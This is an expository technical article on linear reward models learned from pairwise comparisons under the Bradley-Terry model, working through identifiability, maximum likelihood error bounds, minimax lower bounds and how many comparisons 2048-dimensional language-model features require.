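# Linear reward models in preference learning: how the number of features and the shape of the parameter set determine the data needed

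## What is a linear reward model, and how is it learned from comparisons?

Preference learning is the branch of statistics and machine learning that infers how much people value things from the choices they make between them. Someone who struggles to score an essay out of 100 can usually tell which of two essays is better, and a statistical model can turn many such judgments into scores. Early users applied the method to chess tournaments, psychology experiments and taste tests. Today it is a standard step in training language models. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a *reward model* to give higher scores to the responses annotators pick, then train the language model to produce responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators are expensive, so the number of comparisons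 a reward model needs matters in practice.

Most of the theory on that question concerns a simple kind of reward model, the linear one. Write s for the *context*, which is the situation or prompt, and a for a *response* to it. A *feature map* φ turns the two together into a vector of d numbers, and the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers:

r(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s, a)

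The designer chooses φ beforehand, and the d weights in θ are learned from the data. The true parameter θ* holds the weights that govern people's choices, and the estimate θ̂ holds the weights computed from the data. The model is linear in the weights, but the features can depend on the text in any way the designer likes.

Three choices of φ cover most of what follows. The first is a few attributes picked by hand, such as whether an answer is correct and how long it is. The second, used in the classical ranking problem, has one feature per item. φ(a) has a 1 in the place for item a and zeros elsewhere, so d is the number of items and θ lists their scores. The third comes from a pretrained language model. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, remove the model's last layer and use the vector that the remaining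 network computes for a prompt and response. For Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, this vector has d = 2048 entries. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, trained reward models on these frozen features.

Some reward models used in practice are also linear in their final layer. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) writes the score of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model, as a weight vector times the network's final internal state plus a constant, with d = 4096. ArmoRM, the other reward model in the study, combines 19 separate objectives with weights that depend on the prompt, so no single θ describes it. The theory also holds φ fixed, but OpenAI trained the layers that compute φ as well when it built the reward model for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A later section discusses whether to freeze the features.

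### From rewards to votes

The *Bradley-Terry model* links rewards to choices. The probability that response a₁ beats response a₀ in context s is

P(a₁ beats a₀) = σ(r(s, a₁) − r(s, a₀)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t)

Here σ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred 73% of the time, rising to 88% for a difference of 2 and 95% for a difference of 3. When the reward is linear, the difference in rewards equals θ·x, where x = φ(s, a₁) − φ(s, a₀) is the *feature difference*. The preference probability depends on the prompt and responses only through x, so the model is a logistic regression on feature differences, without an intercept.

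Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collect more than twenty justifications for using the logistic function. One of the simplest assumes that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons, so that if A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A beats C at 6 to 1. Logarithms of odds then add, so the log-odds of any comparison must be one item's score minus the other's, which is the Bradley-Terry model. Another justification assumes that a judge perceives each reward with random error. Errors from an extreme-value distribution lead to the logistic function, while normally distributed errors lead to the older model of the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually fit almost identically in practice.

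The more consequential assumption is probably that everyone has the same θ*. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, reprints a small data set in which two judges tasted roast pork from pigs on three diets. The first diet's estimated share of the total worth is about 5% from the first judge's votes and 53% from the second's. Pooling the votes gives an estimate of 25%, which describes neither judge.

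Given n comparisons with feature differences x₁, …, x_n, let yᵢ be 1 if the first response won comparison i and 0 if it lost. The *log-loss* of a candidate θ is

ℓ(θ) = −(1/n) ∑ᵢ { yᵢ log σ(θ·xᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − σ(θ·xᵢ)) }

This is the average negative log-probability of the observed votes under θ, also called binary cross-entropy. The *maximum likelihood estimate* (MLE) is the θ that minimizes it within a *parameter set* Θ, usually the ball of vectors of length at most B. If the minimum lies inside the ball, the estimate solves ∑ᵢ (yᵢ − σ(θ̂·xᵢ)) xᵢ = 0, which means the gaps between votes and predicted probabilities, each multiplied by its feature difference, sum to zero.

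### A worked example

Suppose annotators judge answers to factual questions, and the designer describes each answer by three features: whether it is correct (1 or 0), its length in hundreds of words, and whether it cites a source (1 or 0). Let θ* = (1, −0.5, 0.5). Being correct then adds 1 to an answer's reward, each hundred words subtracts 0.5, and citing a source adds 0.5. Four annotators judge each of three pairs of answers, giving n = 12 comparisons.

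| Pair | φ of first response | φ of second response | Feature difference x | True reward difference | True chance that the first wins | Votes for the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 62% | 3 of 4 |
| B | (1, 3, 1) | (1, 2, 0) | (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 50% | 2 of 4 |
| C | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 1.5 | 82% | 3 of 4 |

Under a candidate θ, the first response wins pair A with probability p_A = σ(θ₁ + θ₂), pair B with probability p_B = σ(θ₂ + θ₃) and pair C with probability p_C = σ(θ₁ + θ₃). The likelihood of the twelve votes is therefore

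p_A³(1 − p_A) × p_B²(1 − p_B)² × p_C³(1 − p_C)

Each factor is largest when the probability equals the observed share of votes. With three unknowns and three independent feature differences, one θ can match all three shares. The logistic function equals 3/4 at log 3 ≈ 1.10 and 1/2 at 0, so the MLE satisfies θ₁ + θ₂ = 1.10, θ₂ + θ₃ = 0 and θ₁ + θ₃ = 1.10, which gives θ̂ = (1.10, 0, 0).

The estimated weight on correctness is close to the true value, but the other two weights are estimated as zero when they should be −0.5 and 0.5. The average log-loss is 0.606 at the estimate θ̂, 0.623 at the true parameter θ*, and 0.693 for a model that gives each response in a comparison a 50% chance of winning. The estimate therefore fits these votes slightly better than the true parameter does, which is normal when fitting a small sample.

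A different problem arises if all four annotators pick the first response in pair C. Any increase in θ₁ + θ₃ then improves the fit, so no finite θ is best. For rankings, Hamilton and colleagues quote a 1957 condition of Ford's that rules this out. It requires that, however the items are split into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other. The corresponding condition for language-model features easily fails. Yao and colleagues report one run with 800 comparisons and 2048 features. If the 800 feature differences are linearly independent, some θ reproduces every vote, even if the annotators voted at random. Scaling up that θ brings the log-loss as close to zero as one likes. The radius B limits the size of θ, which is one reason the theorems assume it.

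### What comparisons cannot identify

The votes depend on θ only through the products θ·xᵢ. Two parameters that give the same products on every compared pair predict the same votes, so collecting more votes on those pairs cannot distinguish them.

Comparisons cannot determine any part of the reward that depends on the prompt alone. A feature that counts the words in the prompt has the same value for both responses, so its entry in every feature difference is zero and any weight would fit the comparisons equally well. The constant in the Skywork score cancels in the same way. Zhu and colleagues give a minimal example with one prompt and two responses, whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature never differs, so comparisons give no information about its weight. This does no harm when developers use the scores to choose among responses to one prompt, because the undetermined part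 cancels there too. It matters when they compare scores across prompts, for instance to discard every response in a data set that scores below some cutoff. Comparisons between responses to different prompts could determine some of the missing part, and Zhu and colleagues remark that their results extend to such data, but the usual data sets only compare responses to the same prompt.

The unit of reward is also a convention. Yao and colleagues divide the reward difference by a noise level before applying the logistic function. Doubling both θ and the noise level leaves every probability unchanged, so most authors set the noise level to 1 and measure reward in log-odds.

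Directions that the comparisons happen not to cover cause more trouble, because later decisions may depend on them. Without pair C, the eight remaining votes in the example determine only θ₁ + θ₂ and θ₂ + θ₃. Adding any multiple of (1, −1, 1) to the estimate changes neither sum, so every vector (1.10 + t, −t, t) fits equally well. These vectors give a reward difference of 1.10 + 2t on pair C. Among those in a ball of radius B = 2, the predicted chance that a correct, sourced answer beats a wrong, unsourced one of the same length ranges from 15% to 92%.

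Many papers deal with identifiability by requiring the entries of θ to sum to zero. Zhu and colleagues impose the constraint for this purpose, and Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) write in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* that it "ensures identifiability". This is right when the features are item indicators and the comparisons link all the items. Adding the same constant to every item's score leaves the reward difference between any two items unchanged, so one may choose the constant freely.

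Bradley's main example illustrates the constraint. Judges compared four versions of a food product 372 times, but never compared the third version with the fourth. They compared each of these with the first and second versions, so the design was connected. Taking logarithms of Bradley's estimated worths and shifting them to sum to zero gives θ̂ ≈ (−0.65, 0.92, 0.10, −0.37). The model then predicts that the third version should beat the fourth about 62% of the time. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change this prediction.

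This justification for the constraint doesn't hold with general features, because the all-ones vector has no special role there and the data may leave a different direction undetermined. In the example without pair C, the constraint selects t = −1.10, so θ̂ = (0, 1.10, −1.10). This estimate is unique, but it gives the correct, sourced response a 25% chance against the wrong, unsourced one, when the true figure is 82%. Nobody judged that pair, and the prediction depends on a value of t that the constraint set without any evidence.

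A sum-to-zero constraint can also introduce error when the comparisons already determine every parameter. With all three pairs, the twelve votes determine θ̂ completely, but θ* sums to 1, so a sum-to-zero parameter set excludes it. The best θ in that set is about (0.69, −0.34, −0.34), which predicts vote shares of 58%, 33% and 58%, while the annotators' actual shares were 75%, 50% and 75%. More data would not remove this error. The same constraint would exclude the true parameter in Das and colleagues' example of poor sampling, which is a multiple of (1/2, √3/2) and so does not sum to zero.

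For general features, identifiability depends on whether the feature differences span every direction that matters. Yao and colleagues drop the sum-to-zero condition and require only that the parameter lie in a ball, which seems the better convention.

### The data covariance and the semi-norm error

The *data covariance* makes "the directions the data explore" precise. It is the d × d matrix

Σ = (1/n)(x₁x₁ᵀ + … + x_nx_nᵀ)

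For any vector v, vᵀΣv is the average of (v·xᵢ)² over the compared pairs. Its square root is the semi-norm ‖v‖_Σ. If v is the estimation error θ̂ − θ*, then v·xᵢ is the error in the estimated reward difference on pair i. The *semi-norm error* ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ is therefore the root mean square error of the estimated reward differences over the compared pairs.

In the full example each pair appears four times among the twelve comparisons, so Σ is the average of three matrices, one for each pair. Its diagonal entries are all 2/3 and its other entries are all 1/3. The estimation error is (0.10, 0.50, −0.50), which makes the reward differences on pairs A, B and C wrong by 0.60, 0 and −0.40. The mean of the squares of these three errors is 0.173, so the semi-norm error is 0.42. The Euclidean norm of the estimation error is 0.71. The semi-norm is smaller because the errors on length and sources cancel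 on pair B, where the longer answer is also the one with a source. When an unsourced answer is compared with a sourced one that is a hundred words shorter, these errors add up, and the estimated reward difference is off by 1.

The prefix "semi" means that a nonzero vector can have length zero. Without pair C, (1, −1, 1) is such a vector, so moving a parameter any distance along it leaves the semi-norm error unchanged. With item indicators as features, the all-ones vector always has length zero, and it gives the only such direction if the comparisons connect all the items. With 800 comparisons of 2048-dimensional features, at least 1,248 independent directions have length zero, because n comparisons span at most n directions. Zhu and colleagues add a small multiple λ of the identity matrix to Σ, which gives every nonzero vector a positive length. This adds a term λB² to their bound on the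 squared error, which reflects how far θ* might lie in directions without data.

Theorists favour the semi-norm because it allows a bound that holds for any set of compared pairs. The bound can hold this generally because the semi-norm counts errors only where there are data, so the semi-norm can be small even when there are large errors elsewhere.

### Where the model comes from

According to Ralph Bradley, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo seems to have first proposed the Bradley–Terry formula in the late 1920s, for rating chess players. Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Bradley's interest came from sensory testing, where tasters tire quickly and find it easier to judge a few samples at a time. In their version, each item i has a positive worth πᵢ and beats item j with probability πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). Setting θᵢ = log πᵢ turns this into the logistic form with item indicators. R.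 Duncan Luce derived the same probabilities from an axiom about choice in 1959, so many authors add his name to the model.

Choice models began to use features in the early 1970s. The economist Daniel McFadden circulated *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* as a working paper in 1972 and published it in 1974. In his model, the value of an alternative is a weighted sum of its measured attributes, and people choose each alternative with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. With two alternatives, this is the linear reward model under Bradley-Terry choice. In 1973, A. Springall made the logarithm of each Bradley-Terry worth a linear function of measured variables, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Bradley-Terry model*. Using features changed the data needs because the number of unknowns no longer grew with the number of items, and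 the model could score an item that nobody had yet compared.

Machine-learning researchers adopted the model for problems in which the learner chooses what to compare. In each round of a *contextual dueling bandit*, the learner receives a new set of options, each with a feature vector, picks two of them, and observes only which one wins. Saha's *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Preference Bandits* (2021) analysed this problem with linear scores, logistic choice and the MLE. Its algorithms keep a running total of the matrices xxᵀ, which equals n times Σ, to track which feature differences are still uncertain. The learner aims to pick two options that both score as high as possible, even while it is learning. Unlike in an ordinary bandit problem, it cannot treat a win as its reward, because it would then keep pairing the best option with the worst to make a win most likely.

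Zhu and colleagues applied the model to RLHF, where the learner works with comparisons that have already been collected. Their bound on the MLE generalises a 2015 result by Shah and colleagues from item indicators to arbitrary feature vectors. It holds for any fixed list of compared pairs and bounds the squared semi-norm error by d/n, up to constants.

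## Why does the error grow with the number of features?

Suppose each comparison isolates one feature, so the two responses differ by 1 in that feature and agree in all the others. If n comparisons cover d features evenly, there are m = n/d votes on each weight, and votes on one feature carry no information about the other weights. If the rewards are also nearly equal, each vote is close to a fair coin toss, and the share of wins among m votes has a standard deviation of about 1/(2√m). The logistic function has a slope of 1/4 at zero, so an error in the share becomes an error about four times as large in log-odds. The estimated weight therefore has a variance of about 4/m, or 4d/n. Each comparison tests a single weight, so the mean squared error of the reward differences is also about 4d/n.

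With 2048 features and 16 votes on each, the typical error in a reward difference is 0.5. Adding features without adding votes leaves fewer votes for each weight, so the error grows.

In real data, the two responses usually differ in many features, so each vote gives information about many weights. The factor d remains even then. The proof below follows Zhu and colleagues, with the constants worked out.

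### The upper bound, step by step

Write Δ = θ̂ − θ* for the estimation error, and let g be the gradient of the log-loss at the true parameter:

g = −(1/n) ∑ᵢ eᵢxᵢ, where eᵢ = yᵢ − σ(θ*·xᵢ)

The noise eᵢ in vote i is the gap between the vote (1 or 0) and its true probability. It averages to zero over repeated votes, so g differs from zero only by chance.

The MLE θ̂ minimizes the log-loss ℓ over Θ. The true parameter θ* is also in Θ, so θ̂ fits the votes at least as well as θ* does (ℓ(θ̂) ≤ ℓ(θ*)). In the twelve-vote example of the previous section, the loss was 0.606 at θ̂ and 0.623 at θ*.

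A lower loss would say little about the distance between θ̂ and θ* if the loss were flat. Its second derivative in a direction v is the average of σ′(θ·xᵢ)(v·xᵢ)², where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. Let γ be the smallest slope over the reward differences that Θ allows. The second derivative is then at least γ‖v‖²_Σ, and Taylor's theorem gives

ℓ(θ̂) ≥ ℓ(θ*) + g·Δ + (γ/2)‖Δ‖²_Σ

The loss really is flat in directions that no compared pair explores, but the semi-norm is zero in those directions too, so the inequality still holds. Combining it with ℓ(θ̂) ≤ ℓ(θ*) leaves

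(γ/2)‖Δ‖²_Σ ≤ −g·Δ

So the estimate can stray from the truth only as far as the noise in the gradient pulls it. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds the right-hand side by ‖g‖_Σ⁺ ‖Δ‖_Σ. Here Σ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of Σ, which inverts Σ on the explored directions and ignores the others, and ‖g‖²_Σ⁺ = gᵀΣ⁺g. Dividing both sides by ‖Δ‖_Σ gives

‖Δ‖_Σ ≤ (2/γ)‖g‖_Σ⁺

It remains to find the size of the noise. Let X be the n × d matrix whose rows are the feature differences, and let e be the list of the n noise terms. Substituting the formula for g gives

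‖g‖²_Σ⁺ = (1/n) eᵀPe, where P = X(XᵀX)⁺Xᵀ

The matrix P is a projection that takes any list of n numbers and returns the closest list of the form (v·x₁, …, v·x_n). These are the lists of reward differences that some parameter vector can produce, and they form a space of at most d dimensions.

The noise terms are independent with mean zero, so the cross terms in eᵀPe vanish on average. Each eᵢ has variance p(1 − p), where p is the true win probability, and this is never more than 1/4. The expected value of eᵀPe is therefore at most a quarter of the trace of P. The trace of a projection equals the dimension of the space it projects onto, which is at most d. Hence the expected value of ‖g‖²_Σ⁺ is at most d/(4n), and

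E‖θ̂ − θ*‖²_Σ ≤ (4/γ²) × d/(4n) = d/(γ²n)

The error grows with the number of features d because a model with more free weights can fit more of the noise in the votes. When the rewards are nearly equal, the n votes have a total noise variance of about n/4. Only the part of this noise that matches a possible pattern of reward differences affects the estimate, and with d free weights that part is about d/n of the total.

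The twelve-vote example has three pairs with four votes each, so P replaces each vote's noise with the average noise on its pair. The first response won pair A three times when the expected number was 2.49, won pair B twice, as expected, and won pair C three times when the expected number was 3.27. This gives eᵀPe = (0.51² + 0² + 0.27²)/4 ≈ 0.08. The expected value is 0.63, and the general bound is d/4 = 0.75, so these votes happened to fall unusually close to their true probabilities. The largest reward difference is 1.5, where the logistic slope is 0.149. With that value for γ, the inequality bounds the semi-norm error by 1.12, and the actual error was 0.42.

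### Zhu and colleagues' lemma

Zhu and colleagues state the result for a single data set rather than on average. Their Lemma 3.1 takes Θ to be a ball of radius B with entries summing to zero. For any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_{Σ+λI} ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB² ), with γ = 1/(2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB))

Here I is the identity matrix, C is an unspecified constant that does not depend on the problem, and L bounds the length of the feature vectors.

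The terms log(1/δ) and λB² are new. The log(1/δ) term appears because the bound has to hold with high probability. The votes are independent and bounded, so eᵀPe is rarely far above its mean, and a standard tail inequality bounds the excess by a term that is small compared with d. The λB² term comes from adding λI to Σ. Two points in a ball of radius B are at most 2B apart, so this increases the squared error by at most 4λB².

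The lemma holds for every positive λ, and its left-hand side is at least the plain semi-norm error. Letting λ shrink to zero therefore removes the extra term and recovers the bound derived above, whether or not Σ is invertible. A positive λ is needed only to bound the error in unexplored directions as well. Zhu and colleagues suggest λ = (d + log(1/δ))/(B²γ²n), which makes the two terms equal and shrinks as data accumulate.

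The printed formula for γ uses LB where it should use 2LB. Since L bounds the features themselves, a feature difference can be as long as 2L and a reward difference as large as 2LB, so the smallest slope is 1/(2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB)). The proof in the paper's appendix and the paper's theorem on rankings split into pairs both use this version, so the lemma seems to contain a misprint. At LB = 1, the correction lowers the slope from 0.197 to 0.105, which makes the bound on the squared error 3.5 times larger. Yao and colleagues let L bound the feature differences instead, so LB is correct under their convention, but their γ is half the smallest slope. Comparing constants across these papers therefore requires checking how each one defines L and γ.

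### Later refinements

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the unspecified constant with explicit numbers. Suppose the smallest eigenvalue of Σ is positive, so that the comparisons explore every direction. With λ = 0, their bound for linear rewards is

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ (1/γ) √( (d + 2√(d log(2/δ)) + 2 log(2/δ))/n )

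At d = 2048 and 95% confidence, the numerator is about 2,229, so the guarantee needs only 9% more comparisons than a bound with d alone in the numerator. The difference is small because the noise averages out over so many directions that its total hardly varies.

The proof omits the factor ½ from Taylor's theorem, as does the proof by Zhu and colleagues. This omission can invalidate a bound with an explicit constant, though it doesn't matter when the constant is unspecified. Here, the proof also overstates the noise in the votes by exactly enough to compensate, so the stated bound is correct.

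Chen and colleagues call their bound tighter because it has no λB² term, which does not shrink as n grows if λ is fixed. For linear rewards this seems a modest gain, because their bound requires Σ to be invertible, and in that case Zhu and colleagues also allow λ = 0, which removes the term. With fewer comparisons than features, Σ is never invertible, so the newer bound does not apply. The improvement is larger for nonlinear rewards, where the earlier bound includes an error that does not go to zero with more data. The newer bound does go to zero, under additional conditions on smoothness and on the size of the parameter set.

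Another refinement removes the need to know the radius B in advance. Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, do this for the ranking problem, where each item has its own score. Without a radius, the MLE exists only when the votes meet Ford's condition. Bong and Rinaldo show that this happens with probability at least 1 − 2/√d if the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the Fisher information is at least 2 log(d)/n. The Fisher information here is Σ with each pair weighted by its logistic slope. For d nearly equal items in a round robin, the condition requires about 4(d − 1) log d comparisons, or about 1,800 for 100 items. Under their condition, not knowing the radius therefore increases the number of comparisons needed by a logarithmic factor. Their error bound also replaces γ with a quantity that depends only on the gaps between items that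 judges compared.

### How many comparisons for 2048 features?

For the 2048 features of Llama-3.2-1B, a reasonable target is a root mean square error of at most 0.5, or a mean squared error of at most 0.25. An error of 0.5 turns a true 50% preference into an estimated 62%.

Large-sample theory predicts that fewer comparisons are needed. As n grows with d fixed, the covariance of the MLE approaches 1/n times the inverse of the Fisher information, a standard result that Zhu and colleagues also state for rankings. When rewards are nearly equal, the Fisher information is Σ/4 and the expected squared semi-norm error is 4d/n, as in the one-feature design. For d = 2048, this error reaches 0.25 at n = 32,768, or about 33,000 comparisons.

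The bound d/(γ²n) gives a more cautious estimate. If we know only that every reward difference lies between −1 and 1, then γ = 0.197, and the bound falls to 0.25 at about 212,000 comparisons.

| Features d | Target root mean square error | Comparisons by the formula 4d/n | Comparisons by the bound d/(γ²n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 48 | 310 |
| 2048 | 0.5 | 33,000 | 212,000 |
| 4096 | 0.5 | 66,000 | 424,000 |
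| 2048 | 0.25 | 131,000 | 848,000 |

Doubling the number of features doubles the comparisons required by both the formula and the bound, and halving the target error quadruples them. At a target error of 0.5, the formula gives 16 comparisons per feature and the bound gives about 103.

The bound is 6.5 times larger than the formula, and most of the gap comes from the proof. A factor of 4 arises because the proof uses only the fact that θ̂ has a lower loss than θ*; a sharper argument for convex parameter sets removes this factor. The remaining factor of 1.6 comes from using the smallest slope for every pair. If every reward difference were 1 in size, large-sample theory would require about 42,000 comparisons, far fewer than 212,000. The lower figures are probably closer to what a well-specified model needs, though the large-sample formula is only approximate with only 16 comparisons per feature.

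### Can a better estimator avoid the factor d?

An upper bound for the MLE does not show whether another method would need fewer comparisons. Statisticians answer such questions with a *minimax lower bound*, a value that no estimator's worst-case error can fall below. An estimator's worst-case error is its largest expected error over all possible true parameters in Θ. The bound has to use the worst case because an estimator that always returns the same vector has no error when that vector is θ*.

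Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved upper and lower bounds of this kind for ranking d items under both the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models. Researchers usually treat d/n as the optimal rate for general features too, but a proof is harder to find. Zhu and colleagues say that an argument like that of Shah and colleagues would establish it, but they do not write it out. They prove a lower bound on the quality of the chosen responses rather than on the estimation error. Yao and colleagues give a full construction with features, but they use it for a theorem about parameters with few nonzero entries.

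Suppose the one-feature design collects 16 votes on each of 2048 features, and each weight is either 0 or 0.125. The corresponding win probabilities are 50% and 53%. Sixteen votes are too few to distinguish these probabilities reliably, so every estimator will get many of the weights wrong. With m votes per feature, the largest difference that cannot be reliably detected shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. The squared error can therefore shrink no faster than 1/m, which equals d/n for d features and n total votes.

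The general proof replaces the separate coins with a large collection of candidate parameters. A simplified version goes as follows.

Let r be the rank of Σ, the number of independent directions covered by the comparisons. A change of coordinates turns the semi-norm on those directions into ordinary length in r dimensions. In these coordinates, the candidates are vectors whose entries are all either 0 or a, with a = 1/(2√n). By the Varshamov-Gilbert lemma, a standard result from coding theory, we can choose at least 2^(r/8) of them so that any two differ in at least r/8 entries. The squared semi-norm distance between any two chosen candidates is therefore at least a²r/8 = r/(32n).

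These candidates are far enough apart to matter, but they produce similar votes. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how easily data can distinguish two probability models. For one Bradley-Terry vote, it is at most an eighth of the squared gap between the two models' reward differences. (Yao and colleagues use a looser constant, which they print as 1.99 for BL = 1, although their formula gives about 0.32.) Over n votes, the total divergence is at most n/8 times the squared semi-norm distance between the two parameters. That squared distance is at most a²r, so the total is at most r/32.

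*Fano's inequality* connects the two facts. Suppose chance picks one of M candidates as the true parameter, and K is the largest divergence between any two of them. Any method of guessing the true one from the votes fails with probability at least

1 − (K + log 2)/log M

Here K is at most 0.031r and log M is at least 0.087r, so when r is large, the guess is wrong more than 60% of the time. An estimate within half the minimum separation of the truth would identify the right candidate. So more than 60% of the time, the squared error is at least a quarter of the minimum squared separation, r/(32n). The worst-case expected squared error is therefore at least about r/(200n) for any estimator.

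The proof by Yao and colleagues has the same structure. One step multiplies sparse vectors by the eigenvectors of Σ, which generally produces parameters that are no longer sparse. This leaves a gap in their theorem about sparse parameters, but it doesn't affect the result here because the parameters can be any vector in the ball.

The constant in this lower bound is so small that the bound would allow a root mean square error of 0.5 with 2048 features after about 40 comparisons. The proof shows only that the error must grow in proportion to r/n. Classical large-sample theory gives the constant. For fixed d and growing n, no estimator can do better than the inverse Fisher information throughout a small neighbourhood of θ*, and the MLE attains that limit. For nearly equal rewards and a Σ of full rank, the limit is 4d/n.

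#### When the lower bound applies

All the candidates have to lie in Θ, which requires n to be large enough. Yao and colleagues state this condition in terms of λ, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of Σ. With the constants used here, the condition for a ball of radius B is that n be at least r/(4B²λ). If the feature differences have length at most L, the eigenvalues of Σ add up to at most L², so λ is at most L²/r and the condition requires n to be at least r²/(4B²L²). For BL = 1 and r = 2048, this is about a million comparisons.

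With fewer comparisons, a small ball can make estimation much easier. The proof of the upper bound showed that (γ/2)‖Δ‖²_Σ ≤ −g·Δ. Bounding the right-hand side by the ordinary lengths of g and Δ gives an expected squared error of at most 2BL/(γ√n), which does not contain d. If BL = 1, this bound falls to 0.25 at about 1,700 comparisons, however many features there are. The guarantee of 212,000 is still valid in that case, but very loose.

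The factor d is unavoidable when the parameter set is large enough to hold the candidates. In the one-feature design, a cap of 1 on each reward difference still allows θ to have length √d, which is about 45 for 2048 features. The candidates then fit once n exceeds d/4, and d/n is the right rate for any realistic sample. So even when reward differences are at most 1, the amount of data a model needs depends on whether that limit comes from a cap on each difference or from a short parameter vector. A later section covers parameter sets that contain only short vectors.

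### Rank counts, not the nominal d

Both bounds contain r, the rank of Σ, rather than d. In the upper bound, the trace of P equals the number of independent directions among the feature differences, which is r. Replacing r with d is convenient but can only weaken the result. In the lower bound, the candidates differ only along explored directions, so r appears from the start, as Yao and colleagues point out.

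The number of features exceeds the rank whenever features are redundant or constant within pairs. Features that depend only on the prompt add nothing to the rank. Recording an answer's length both in words and in hundreds of words gives two features but only one direction. Replacing length with three indicators for short, medium and long answers adds only two directions, because the indicators always sum to 1. None of these redundant features raises the semi-norm error or the number of comparisons needed to reduce it.

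For d items with one indicator each, Σ is the Laplacian of the comparison graph, in which a line joins each pair of items that judges have compared. If the graph is connected, the rank is d − 1, so the four versions of the food product in Bradley's example give a rank of 3. If the items fall into c groups with no comparisons between them, the rank is d − c. The semi-norm error is then slightly smaller than for a connected graph, but the data can't show how items in different groups compare. The lower rank therefore helps only if the missing directions don't matter for later decisions.

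With fewer comparisons than features, as in Yao and colleagues' run with 800 comparisons, the rank r can equal n, and r/(γ²n) is then 1/γ². For reward differences between −1 and 1, that is about 26. This bound is useless, because the squared gap between two reward differences in that range is at most 4. Until n is well above r, a useful bound has to rely on something other than this argument, such as a short parameter vector.

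Rank also counts a barely explored direction the same as a well-explored one. Let s be the eigenvalue of Σ in some direction. For nearly equal rewards, the variance of the estimate in that direction is about 4/(ns), which is large when s is small. The semi-norm multiplies this variance by s, so every explored direction contributes about 4/n. Adding λI to Σ makes each direction's contribution proportional to s/(s + λ). Zhu and colleagues bound each of these fractions by 1, and a later section shows how much smaller their sum can be.

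Shah and colleagues' bounds on the error in the scores depend on all the eigenvalues of the Laplacian, not only on its rank, and so on which pairs the judges compare. Suppose judges make 9,900 comparisons among 100 nearly equal items. A round robin compares each of the 4,950 pairs twice. A chain compares each item only with its neighbours, with 100 votes on each of the 99 links. Both designs have rank 99, and in both the large-sample formula gives a root mean square error of 0.2 on the compared pairs. The round robin compares every pair, so this figure covers all of them. In the chain, the errors add up from link to link, and the typical error in the reward difference between the first item and the last is about 2.

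## What does a small estimation error guarantee about rankings and chosen responses?

As the chain of 100 items showed, the semi-norm error can be small even when errors on pairs that nobody compared are large. Developers mostly use a reward model to rank new responses or pick one, so they need to know how far the guarantee applies to those responses.

### From the compared pairs to new ones

The simplest conversion is to ordinary distance. If λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, then ‖Δ‖²_Σ = ΔᵀΣΔ is at least λ_min‖Δ‖², and so

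‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ / √λ_min

In the twelve-vote example, Σ has eigenvalues 4/3, 1/3 and 1/3, so the semi-norm error of 0.42 limits the distance to 0.72. The actual distance was 0.71. The bound is nearly exact because the error lies almost entirely in the directions with the smallest eigenvalue.

With many features, a small semi-norm error gives only a loose bound on the distance, even if the data cover every direction equally. If each feature difference has length 1, the d eigenvalues sum to 1, so the bound on the squared distance is at least d times the squared semi-norm error. It therefore grows in proportion to d²/n rather than d/n. For 2048 features, a semi-norm error of 0.5 guarantees, at best, that the distance is at most 22.6. That is about half the length of θ* itself, which must be about 45 to produce typical reward differences of 1 in such data.

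Distance matters less than the error on a particular new pair. Let z be the feature difference of that pair. The error in its estimated reward difference is Δ·z, and if z lies within the explored directions, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

|Δ·z| ≤ ‖Δ‖_Σ ‖z‖_Σ⁺, where ‖z‖²_Σ⁺ = zᵀΣ⁺z

The factor ‖z‖_Σ⁺ measures how poorly the data cover the pair. In the chain, its square is 99 for two neighbours and 9,801 for the two ends, so the typical error at the ends is about ten times larger. In the twelve-vote example, its square is 3 for each compared pair and 6 for the pair with an unsourced answer and a sourced one a hundred words shorter. The bound for that last pair is 0.42 × √6 ≈ 1.02, and the actual error was 1. If z is not in the span of the explored directions, only the radius B limits the error.

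#### A typical pair and the worst pair

The bound was nearly exact with three features, but with thousands it is usually far too loose. Suppose Σ is invertible. The average of xᵢᵀΣ⁻¹xᵢ over the compared pairs is the trace of Σ⁻¹Σ, which is d, so a typical pair has ‖z‖_Σ⁺ ≈ √d. Multiplying this by a semi-norm error of order √(d/n) gives a bound of order d/√n. But the semi-norm error is the root mean square error over the compared pairs, so a typical pair has an error of order √(d/n), smaller than the bound by a factor of √d.

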